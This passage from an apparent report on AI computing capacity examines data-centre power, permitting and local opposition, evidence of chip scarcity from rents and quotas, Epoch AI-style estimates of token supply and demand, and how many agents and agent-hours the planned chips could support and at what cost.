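The first two rows come from Pandey and colleagues and the last from Rabobank. Piston engines resemble those in ships and lorries, and fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it. Factories for both are expanding quickly. The engine maker INNIO, for example, plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW in 2030. But an engine ordered in December 2026 would arrive between March and December 2028, and the largest models can take another ten months to install. On-site power in 2028 will therefore come mostly from equipment builders have already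 ordered and from fuel cells.

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generation at AI data centres, but expect such generation to power only about 3 GW of IT capacity at the end of 2026. The 75 GW includes spare machines. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is getting more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, or over 2.1 GW in total, to power 1.4 GW of IT capacity. At that ratio, 75 GW of generators would support about 50 GW of IT capacity.

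How much of this on-site power will be running by the end of 2028 depends on how fast installation speeds up. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site power to at least double each year for several years. Doubling twice would bring it to 12 GW of IT power, or about 16 GW with cooling and other loads, which is half of what Morgan Stanley counted on from its workarounds. Tripling twice would bring it to 27 GW of IT power, or 35 GW in all, which would be enough. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues ask in their headline whether the total could pass 40 GW by 2028, which would take growth of about 3.7-fold a year if that figure also refers to IT power.

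SemiAnalysis has tended to be optimistic about timing. In September, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that operations at Shackelford were about to start, although a state filing gives February 2027 as the completion date for the first building. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect 21 GW of new US data-centre capacity in 2026, about twice what SynMax thought likely, though the two firms may be counting different things. It seems reasonable to expect capacity to grow two- to threefold, which would leave some sites without power in 2028.

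An on-site plant can also be delayed by shortages, because it needs its own transformers and switchgear, often the same types that the data centre is waiting for. It must also handle the rapid swings in demand from AI training without a grid to help absorb them. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, demand jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second, which wore out the turbines' shafts. Its owner, xAI, added 150 MW of batteries to smooth the demand.

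### Switching off at the peak

Data centres could also use the grid's idle capacity if they agreed to stop drawing power in the few hours when demand is highest. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that cutting data centres' yearly consumption by 0.25% in this way would free 76 GW of capacity across the United States. That is about as much as Morgan Stanley expects all US data centres to need in 2028.

A cut of 0.25% is equivalent to a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year. For the example site, with yearly costs of $10.4 billion, the lost time is worth about $26 million, far less than an on-site plant would cost. In the invented region above, data centres that switched off on the hottest afternoons would not add to the 85 GW peak, so the grid operator could connect much more than 2 GW.

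Texas is furthest along in making electricity use flexible, with a 2025 law that requires large users to accept curtailment in emergencies. Brooks and colleagues report that ERCOT expects this to cut the growth in peak demand by 84%. But flexible use doesn't help a site whose local lines or substation are too small. Customers who pay for AI around the clock may also not accept an outage during curtailment, so the operator needs batteries, backup generators or spare chips elsewhere. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be using power flexibly if it were easy.

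### Permission for the power plant

A developer who builds a gas plant instead of relying on the grid needs an air permit, which can take a year or more even in fast states. The main federal threshold for simple gas turbines and engines is 250 tons a year of any one pollutant, above which a plant faces a full review with air-quality modelling and public comment. According to Holbrook and colleagues, a plant with good emission controls reaches 250 tons of nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW. A plant for a gigawatt campus is therefore well above the threshold unless the developer divides it up, limits its hours or uses cleaner technology.

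The developer of Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in New Mexico, tried most of these. In November 2025 it applied for permits for two separate plants, each with emissions just under 250 tons. The state's environment department objected that it could not enforce limits set so close to the threshold, and the public submitted about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. In August the state's supreme court halted the permit proceedings, and in September it refused to let them resume.

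The gas supply was also late. The pipeline was due to open on 15 August 2026, but on that date it had no approved route. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected the site to have no power before 2029. By September, Holbrook and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, expected gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028, provided that several approvals came through. Power in 2028 is therefore possible, but far from assured.

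Developers can also choose a jurisdiction where permits are easier to get. xAI put its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and the power plant for it just across the state line in Mississippi, where the turbines could run for up to 12 months without an air permit. In Texas, a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant got its permit in under a month for a $900 fee. The permit is weak evidence that anyone will build the plant, since it requires no tenant, financing or gas supply.

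### Votes and moratoria

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

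The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. States with many data centres, such as Virginia and Iowa, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. More recently, an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in PJM's wholesale prices to data centres, according to Ostrovsky. Voters in Virginia have more reason to worry than most, because data centres could use 41–59% of the state's electricity by 2030, up from 25% now (E&E News, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*). In July, Virginia's regulator ordered the utility Dominion to make large new customers contribute to the cost of lines and substations built for them. Such charges add little to the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity and answer at least one of the objections to new sites.

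Votes against data centres show how unpopular they are, but the number of measures is a poor guide to lost capacity, because a town can ban something that nobody had planned to build there. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills for a moratorium, a temporary halt to new construction permits. Maine's legislature passed one, which the governor vetoed, but developers had planned less than 5 MW in the whole state. At least four counties in Indiana enacted moratoriums, and none of them had a data centre. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that opponents often stop projects that are still only plans, but rarely stop one that has funding and equipment. Hearings and rights-of-way instead delay well-funded projects by months.

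That was before the November votes, and Morgan Stanley's analysts were more worried by August. According to Lichtenberg, they wrote that "capital alone no longer clears a site" and that opposition grows faster than a project's size. This matters because most planned AI capacity is in very large campuses. The analysts advised developers to stay below the sizes that trigger special rules, such as 50 MW in New York. A gigawatt campus would have to be split into 20 sites, each with its own grid connection and neighbours.

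Opposition can also reduce the power supply, so a county that rejects a gas plant or a solar farm may delay a data centre a hundred miles away. Since 2020, developers in PJM's region have abandoned about 24 GW of power plants that had signed connection agreements. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues name denied permits as one of the main reasons, along with late equipment and failed financing.

### Whether capacity disappears or moves

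Refused projects often move elsewhere, and many go to Texas. Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Bottleneck* reports a survey by Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells, in which the state's data-centre capacity passes 40 GW by 2028, nearly 30% of the national total. Those figures imply more than 130 GW nationwide, far above Morgan Stanley's 74 GW, so they probably reflect what developers hope to build more than what is likely to open. A shift towards Texas is still believable because the state has cheap gas, quick permits and a grid operator that connects new power plants faster than any other.

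According to Works in Progress, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028. Most new data centres there will have to bring their own generators or agree to switch off when demand peaks. Other regions have spare generating capacity, but S&P Global found that developers plan a disproportionate share of new data centres for the most constrained grids, such as PJM's.

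Moving to another site also takes time, which matters more for 2028 than for 2030. Suppose a developer loses a site in December 2026. If it can move immediately to land that already has permits and power, and builds at Abilene's pace, its first building could be running in April 2028. If it must first spend a year getting an air permit, and waits for the permit before clearing the land, the date becomes April 2029. The national total for 2030 might be the same in both cases, but in the second the site adds nothing in 2028. Companies preparing several sites can speed up another one if they have the generators and transformers for it, but a smaller developer with a single site cannot.

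## Whether computing power is scarce now

Delays in building data centres will hold back AI work only if companies want more computing power than they can get. If that is already true, cloud companies should have almost no chips left to rent and customers waiting for more. AI developers should be limiting how much each subscriber can use, or charging more for the same service. Rents for chips already in service should also be rising. Rents are the most useful sign because a chip from 2022 does no more work each year, while newer chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that cost-effectiveness improves by roughly 30% a year, so in a balanced market the rent on an existing chip should fall by almost a quarter each year (1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77).

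### What the cloud companies report

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said on an earnings call in November 2026, "We are largely sold out through 2027." According to Thoelcke, prices for the company's older Nvidia chips, from the Ampere and Hopper generations of 2020 and 2022, had risen 30–50% in one quarter. Oracle reported 97.9% use of its GPUs in its latest quarter and renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium. If those contracts had run for three years, the rent in a balanced market would have fallen to 46% of its old level by renewal, so the customers paid about 2.6 times what they could otherwise have expected.

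Oracle's 97.9% is probably the share of its chips that are rented out, not the share in use at a given moment, since large AI data centres use only 60–80% of their power capacity on average. CoreWeave's price rise may apply to few chips, because a company that is nearly sold out has little old capacity to rent again. The queue is also easy to exaggerate, because a customer who can't find chips will ask several clouds for the same capacity, much as developers file several grid requests for one data centre. The television host Jim Cramer said Intrator had told him that CoreWeave was "10 times oversubscribed for 2027", a figure that may include such duplicate requests.

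CoreWeave also benefits when people believe in a shortage, because customers are more willing to pay early if they think the chips will run out. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company's shares had lost more than 40% in a month and that some of its bonds had recently yielded over 16%. Intrator expects most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027 to come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia.

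Customers' prepayments to CoreWeave are some evidence that computing power is scarce. Customers advanced the company $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, and it expects $9 billion of prepayments, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Customers who pay early risk losing money if CoreWeave fails before it delivers. Some probably got a discount for taking that risk, but few would take it if they could easily rent the same chips from Amazon or Microsoft.

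### What buyers have paid

Epoch AI, which doesn't rent out chips, estimated that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. This is one rounded, industry-wide figure, so it can't confirm CoreWeave's much steeper increase, but it also suggests that computing power is scarce. So does Flight's observation in August that chip rents were holding firm while token prices fell.

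Two large deals suggest that some buyers pay far more for computing power than it costs to provide. Google is renting 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 from SpaceX for about $11 billion a year. If those GPUs are in 72-chip racks that draw 130 kilowatts each, they need about 0.2 GW of IT power. In the break-even example in the section on investors' returns, a gigawatt costs $10.4 billion a year, including interest. At that rate, Google's capacity should cost about $2.1 billion a year, roughly a fifth of what it is paying. The newest racks cost more than the example assumes, and SpaceX may want to recover its money before the contract ends in 2029. But even if the true cost were twice as high, Google would be paying a large premium for chips it can use immediately.

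Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. That is more than Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025, and Epoch AI suspects Anthropic is paying well above the usual price.

High rents for chips show that AI developers want more of them than they can get at the old price. Some of the rent money comes from investors, so high rents don't show that the developers' customers will pay enough to cover them. If investors cut their funding, part of the shortage would disappear without anyone building a data centre.

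### Limits on subscribers

Epoch AI reported that by May 2026 Anthropic had reduced how much its customers could use its models at peak hours and was offering incentives to use them at other times. Subscriptions make this kind of rationing convenient, because a provider short of chips can reduce the usage a fee covers without changing the fee. The big providers have mostly kept their monthly fees unchanged and added more expensive plans. If a $20 plan covers 80 tasks a month instead of 100, the price per task rises from 20 to 25 cents.

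Anthropic's off-peak incentives make sense only if it has spare chips outside peak hours. At least part of its shortage was therefore limited to peak hours, and customers can ease that part by running agents overnight.

Rising prices for AI of a given quality would be another sign of scarcity, but in most of the market these prices keep falling. They can fall even when chips are scarce.

### How many tokens the chips could produce

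Epoch AI's May 2026 article on a possible compute crunch compares how many tokens existing chips could produce with how many people might want. Its calculation starts with the rack from the first section, which has 72 Nvidia GB200 chips and runs Kimi K2.6 for users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000.

The rack has to do arithmetic and fetch data from memory, and Epoch AI assumes that whichever takes longer sets the pace. For each user, the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond for the input and 0.5 for the answer. Fetching the model's parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds, or 869 in all for the input and the 1,000 output tokens. It also needs 0.5 milliseconds per user to fetch the stored results for that user's text. While the memory is busy with one batch of answers, the chips can start the arithmetic for the next batch of inputs. With *B* users at once, then,

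*time per batch = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds*

| Users at once | Arithmetic | Memory | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 |
| 500 | 750 ms | 1,119 ms | 447,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 |
| 1,500 | 2,250 ms | 1,619 ms | 667,000 |

The rack's output rises as more users share each fetch, up to 869 users. Beyond that, the rack's arithmetic speed limits output, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. Epoch AI's fuller calculation, which adds speculative decoding and treats attention separately, gives a little over 600,000 tokens a second.

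Real racks fall short of this, so Epoch AI calibrated the calculation against 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version of the model. The runs come from InferenceX, a collection of speed tests by SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections cut the rack's estimated output to 400,000 tokens a second.

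Nvidia had sold about 27,000 such racks by the end of 2025, which could together produce about 11 billion tokens a second. Adding 21,000 racks of the newer GB300 chips raises the total to about 20 billion. The same racks would produce 6 billion if each request had 25,000 input tokens, which is typical of coding agents, and 500 million if each had 128,000.

### How many tokens people might want

Epoch AI used two kinds of evidence on demand, the first of which is recorded traffic. The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, four times Google's volume. Google's count very likely includes the text users send as well as the answers. If Exponential View's does too, and inputs are eight times as long as answers, the world was generating only about 570 million output tokens a second. The racks could have generated about 35 times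 as many. Longer inputs reduce that margin, but it is still about twelvefold at 128,000 tokens per request.

The second kind of evidence extrapolates from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If that share of the world's engineers matched Meta's average or Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

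The demand range lies mostly inside the supply range, so whether computing power is scarce now depends on which ends of the two ranges one compares. That choice also greatly changes the date when demand would overtake supply, assuming Epoch AI's growth rates of 3.4-fold a year for supply and tenfold for demand from the end of 2025.

| Input per request | Supply per second | Date if demand starts at 200 million | Date if demand starts at 4 billion |
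|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | early 2030 | mid-2027 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | early 2029 | spring 2026 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | late 2026 | already eight times too little |

The alarming bottom-right corner compares supply for inputs of 128,000 tokens with demand that Epoch AI calculated assuming 25,000 input tokens per request. With 25,000-token inputs, the chips could have met even the highest demand estimate at the end of 2025. If inputs were 128,000 tokens long, Meta's 60 trillion tokens would contain only a fifth as many output tokens, so the demand estimate would have to fall too. The case for a shortage therefore rests more on demand growing faster than supply than on a shortfall in 2025.

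### The weakest assumptions

The tenfold growth in demand is the weakest part of that case. It counts only tokens that providers served, and many of those may have come from models much smaller than Kimi K2.6. The Apple figure is also weak, because $300 is a spending limit and most engineers may spend much less.

The choice of model matters about as much. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a stronger model from April 2026, costs $30. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Moonshot sells Kimi at close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run, and the same chips could produce only about a quarter as many tokens with it. If all the recorded traffic went to a model like GPT-5.5, the spare capacity would shrink from 12–35 times to about 3–9 times.

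Other simplifications make supply look too large. Epoch AI assumed that all these racks were answering requests, though developers keep many chips for research and some were not yet in service. It also averaged demand over the whole day, though engineers do most of their work in office hours. The figure of 400,000 tokens a second is extrapolated from calibration tests on systems much smaller than a full rack.

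Some of the errors make the estimate of supply too low. The racks in the calculation account for only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI also treated each request as a single exchange, so the rack processes the whole input from scratch. Caching would considerably raise the supply for long tasks.

None of this refutes the evidence from rents. Recorded token traffic alone is too small to explain why clouds are sold out, but the same chips also train models, run experiments and serve models larger than Kimi K2.6.

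### Growth since May

Capacity for agents has grown faster than the May article suggested. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 Epoch AI finding by Li, estimates that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The estimate uses chip sales and a new index of how well each chip runs models. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

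Memory is a particular problem in long agent sessions. According to SemiAnalysis, operators have to move parts of the conversation in these sessions into slower storage. A GB300 rack has about 55% more high-bandwidth memory than a GB200 rack, so it can hold more or longer sessions in that memory, although it fetches data no faster.

If demand still grows tenfold a year and agent capacity grows by the new figure of 4.6 times, the ratio of demand to capacity rises by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9. The gap still widens, but the 4.6 figure covers only one year, and a new generation of chips can bring a jump that isn't repeated the next year.

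Raw computing power is growing more slowly than before. The world's installed stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. The amount that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock's growth tends towards that lower rate as recent chips make up more of it. Epoch AI also found hints of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant. They may reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

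Google's TPU chips are an exception. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled in one quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is about a tenth of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

Demand from the leading developers is also growing quickly. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured how much OpenAI's researchers use agents, valued at the prices customers pay. Monthly doubling would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, so it can't last. The researchers may also use agents for work that customers wouldn't consider worth the price, but OpenAI still can't offer customers the chips that work uses.

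### Who uses the chips

The companies that complain most about scarce computing power used less than half of it in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 12–16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of that year, depending on how long installation takes.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million |
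| Google DeepMind | somewhat under 2 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | about 1 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the running total. With Google and Meta included, the five developers probably had less than half. The figures for Google and Meta are rough because both companies divide their chips between frontier models and older uses. Meta, for instance, also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements in people's feeds, and Google rents many of its own to cloud customers. Smaller AI developers, open models, image and video generators and scientific models account for much of the rest.

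This means the leading developers can grow faster than the world's supply by outbidding other users. In the Colossus deal, for example, Anthropic obtained all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built for its own models, without waiting for new chips to be made. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing was reportedly about $3 billion in early 2026, and Epoch AI puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

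OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep outbidding other buyers for computing power indefinitely. Suppose the two companies together had 20% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, the top of Epoch AI's range, and that they quadruple their computing power every year.

| | World stock triples each year | World stock grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| The two companies' share, end of 2028 | 47% | 73% |
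| Yearly growth for everyone else | 2.6-fold | 1.8-fold |

In both cases everyone else still gets more computing power each year. But at the slower growth rate, the two companies would have most of the world's supply by the end of 2028 and could grow little faster than chip production after that. They would probably meet resistance earlier, since Google and Meta own their chips and earn a lot from advertising that depends on those chips. Other firms also use much of the computing power the two companies gain. A bank that uses Claude, for example, is using Anthropic's chips.

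### Which work is being rationed

In late 2026, computing power is most clearly scarce for buyers who want large blocks of chips. A developer that wants thousands of GPUs in 2027 and has no contract must pay a high rent, pay in advance or wait. This is hardest on small AI companies and research groups, which can't outbid Google or Anthropic.

Agents that run the largest models on long tasks come next, because peak-hour quotas affect them more than they affect someone who asks a few questions a day. Prices also limit some use, as firms keep the strongest models for their most valuable work, such as programming. Agents can avoid some of the limits by running at night, unless they handle customer service.

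Providers show little sign of rationing short chatbot conversations, search summaries or work that a small model does well. Epoch AI calculates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 could have run a trillion-parameter model to answer every request to Google, with plenty of capacity left. Most companies that don't yet use AI could therefore start with these kinds of work now without being stopped by a shortage of chips. A shortage could stop them later if they tried to hand whole jobs to agents at the same time as everyone else.

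## How much work the planned capacity could do

Giving whole jobs to agents would take far more computing power than answering questions. Epoch AI estimates that the chips due by the end of 2027 could still run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's strongest models, or billions on cheaper ones, as Li and Bye (2026) summarise in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the range for the strongest models at 33–171 million agents running at once. Most of these chips should be in service during 2028, so the estimate is a reasonable guide to what AI could do that year, although it leaves out chips that ship in 2028.

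### From memory to agents

The estimate starts with high-bandwidth memory, because its supply limits how many AI chips companies can make. Epoch AI projected how much of this memory would ship from 2025 through 2027, then calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips it could supply. Each GB300 has 288 gigabytes, so a billion gigabytes is enough for about 3.5 million chips. Some of the memory will go into other companies' chips, so Epoch AI calls the result GB300-equivalents.

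It then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each can serve. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model, such as those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Memory matters here too, because the chips have to hold each agent's history as well as the model. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read.

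In one test in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, the type used in GB300 systems, handled 384 agent sessions at once, or 48 per chip. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model. At this rate, Epoch AI's upper figure of 1.9 billion agents on the same model would need about 40 million chips. Epoch AI may have used a different rate, so this is only a rough reconstruction.

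At 130 kilowatts per 72-chip rack, 40 million chips would draw about 72 GW. Morgan Stanley expects the world to have 120 GW of data-centre capacity in 2028, which would be enough to house them, though there may not be enough room for them by the end of 2027. Li and Bye warn that construction could delay some of the hardware.

The number of agents a chip can run also depends on how fast each one has to work, and a chip that runs twice as many agents at half the speed does no more work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, therefore sets a speed before counting how many agents a system can run. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the company's slowest service level requires 20 tokens a second for at least three-quarters of requests, and its fastest requires 180.

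The choice of model makes an even bigger difference. Stewart reports that the chips could run only 30–60 million agents on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the most demanding of the five models in the estimate. Epoch AI also used the cost of an hour of agent time, presumably because outsiders can run speed tests on DeepSeek's model but not on Anthropic's. If Anthropic's prices include a large profit, Fable 5 needs less hardware than its price suggests, and the lower estimate of 33 million agents is too low.

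### From agents to working hours

There are 168 hours in a week, so an agent that never stops supplies as much time as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. For the two ends of the frontier range, that gives

*33 million × 168 ÷ 40 ≈ 139 million full-time equivalents*

*171 million × 168 ÷ 40 ≈ 718 million full-time equivalents*

The same calculation gives 8 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, so even the lowest figure exceeds their combined working hours.

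This conversion compares time, not output, and agents' speed relative to people varies widely between tasks. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on a personal website, put the number of digital employees at only 6.8 million in March 2026. But it suggested that each could produce as much code and as many documents as 10 to 100 people, equivalent to 68–680 million people in total. Agents had no such advantage in desktop software, where they have to click through menus. In a test of such tasks, the best agent succeeded about as often as people (72.7% against 72.4%), but agents typically need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

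### Which assumptions matter most

The table starts from 75 million agents, the geometric midpoint of the frontier range, and changes one assumption at a time. The 44% is Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the share of OpenAI's computing power that went to inference in 2025. The 20% is the share that Li and Bye assumed would serve paying customers when they estimated revenue.

| Change to the starting point | Full-time equivalents |
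|---|---|
| None | 315 million |
| A fifth of the chips are not yet running | 252 million |
| 44% of the computing power serves customers | 139 million |
| 20% of the computing power serves customers | 63 million |
| Agents have work for only 40 hours a week | 75 million |
| Half of the agents' time goes on failed attempts | 158 million |
| Each unit of computing power serves 1.8 times as many agents | 567 million |
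| One agent-hour does ten hours of human work | 3.2 billion |
| All agents use Claude Fable 5 (low estimate) | 139 million |
| All agents use DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 billion |

The choice of model matters most, with a 58-fold difference between the last two rows. The amount of work an agent does in an hour matters second most. A delay to a fifth of the chips matters least, and even if two-fifths were late, the total would fall only to 189 million. The 1.8-fold improvement in the table is close to the gain per unit of computing power that Li found for the past year.

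The assumptions aren't independent, though. A cheaper model will probably fail more often on difficult work, so some of its 8 billion workers' worth of time would go to repeated attempts or unusable work.

### Counting tokens instead of agents

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate covered only OpenAI and used tokens instead of memory. GPT-5 processed perhaps 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing GPT-5's daily tokens by a person's gives about 80 million digital workers.

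That assumes a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also looked at software tasks for which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had measured how long people take. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which implies the equivalent of 2.4–24 million workers. Combining the two approaches gave a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

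The 2025 method at least connects computing power to finished tasks, while the 2026 estimate counts how many sessions the chips can hold and how long they can run. It also covers all the world's chips, including those used for research. The rise from 7 million to over 100 million is therefore weak evidence of how fast the digital workforce has grown.

Another approach divides computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses. OpenAI's inference chips could do about 10²⁵ calculations a day, and a common guess for the brain is 10¹⁵ a second, so

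*10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000 workers*

Epoch AI describes this result as about 500 times smaller than its own. Based on Epoch's published figures, it is about 60 times smaller than the median of 7 million and nearly 700 times smaller than the 80 million based on thinking speed.

The gap is so large because a model does far less arithmetic to produce a token than the brain is assumed to do in the same time. At human thinking speed, GPT-5 would produce about eight tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that each token takes 100–600 billion calculations, so the model would do 1–5 trillion a second, 200 to 1,200 times fewer than the brain. The brain also has to control a body. More importantly, the brain calculation isn't based on any task, so it is a poor way to predict how many people's work AI could do.

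### The cost of an agent-hour

Li and Bye estimate that AI companies would earn $2.6–5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of the computing power served customers at current prices. If the lower figure goes with 33 million agents,

*$2.6 trillion ÷ (33 million × 20% × 8,760 hours) ≈ $45 per agent-hour*

Token prices give a lower figure for a moderately busy agent. According to Forkast, Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million new input tokens, $50 per million output tokens and $0.25 per million tokens reread from a cache. This estimate assumes the agent takes 120 steps an hour, rereading 100,000 tokens and receiving 2,000 new ones at each step.

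| Tokens | Number per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 200,000 | $10.00 |
| New input | 240,000 | $2.40 |
| Reread from cache | 12 million | $3.00 |
| Total | | $15.40 |

The same hour would have cost $24.40 before September 2026, when Anthropic cut the price of cached tokens from $1 to $0.25. The cut saves 37%, within the 25–45% that Anthropic expected. An agent that works faster or has a longer history costs more per hour, so $15 and $45 are both plausible.

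Epoch AI put a software engineer's pay at $50–100 an hour. A customer-service worker in the United States earns about $20. The table shows how many agent-hours an employer could buy with one hour of each worker's wages.

| Occupation | Agent-hours at $15.40 | Agent-hours at $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 3.2–6.5 | 1.1–2.2 |
| Customer-service worker | 1.3 | 0.4 |

An engineering manager can afford some failed attempts even at the higher price, but a call centre can't and would do better with a cheaper model. If prices followed hardware use, an agent on DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost less than $1 an hour. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that Claude Fable 5.2, the current version, is already too expensive for many tasks.

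Competition could change these figures quickly. In November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claimed that its GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. If that were true of office work in general, the $45 hour would cost $2.25. OpenAI's comparison with its main rival is weak evidence for such a large claim, but Kan and colleagues also ranked the OpenAI model first on their own 206 tasks. However, they judged it bad at software engineering, the field in which companies use agents most.

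### Why cheaper AI can mean larger bills

Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell by about 47% a quarter over three years. At that rate, the price after a year is 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of what it was, a 13-fold drop. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, as Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The price fell four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing.

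*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats the report's most striking example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on an exam of PhD-level science questions at $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold drop. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months, so the example is far from typical.

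Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices adjusted for quality fell by about 52% a year, compared with 92% in Epoch AI's figures. One reason for the gap is that Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that reaches each score, while Zhu's data include the more expensive models that many customers still use. Zhu's estimate also depended on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out those whose questions models might have seen in training, the rate changed by two-thirds.

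Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, used more tokens as each token got cheaper. The price per task matters more to employers than the price of a fixed exam score. The finding doesn't contradict Emberson and Roodman, since a customer can pay the same for a task as last year and get better work.

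Spending rises whenever purchases grow by a larger factor than prices fall. If the cost of a task drops from $13 to $1 and companies buy 20 times as many, they spend 54% more. Google's token volume rose about 330-fold in two years, while the price of GPT-4-level quality fell about 60-fold, according to GTMnow's *The Token Price Collapse (And Why AI Costs Still Increase)*. Not all of those tokens were of GPT-4-level quality, but if they had been, the two figures would imply a 5.5-fold increase in spending.

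Customers also keep moving to better models. IMD, a Swiss business school, says last year's capability is becoming almost free while this year's stays expensive. A company that always buys the strongest model may therefore never see its bill fall 13-fold, although the work it automated a year earlier could now be very cheap.

### Why agent-hours are not jobs

A company pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, multiplies the token cost of an attempt by the expected number of attempts, which is 1 divided by the chance of success. In its example, an agent's task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, which cost $1.20 per attempt at Fable 5.1's prices without caching.

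| Chance of success | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|
| 90% | $1.33 |
| 50% | $2.40 |
| 10% | $12.00 |

The formula treats attempts as independent, but a model that misunderstands a task once will often misunderstand it again. The true cost at the bottom of the table is therefore higher than shown.

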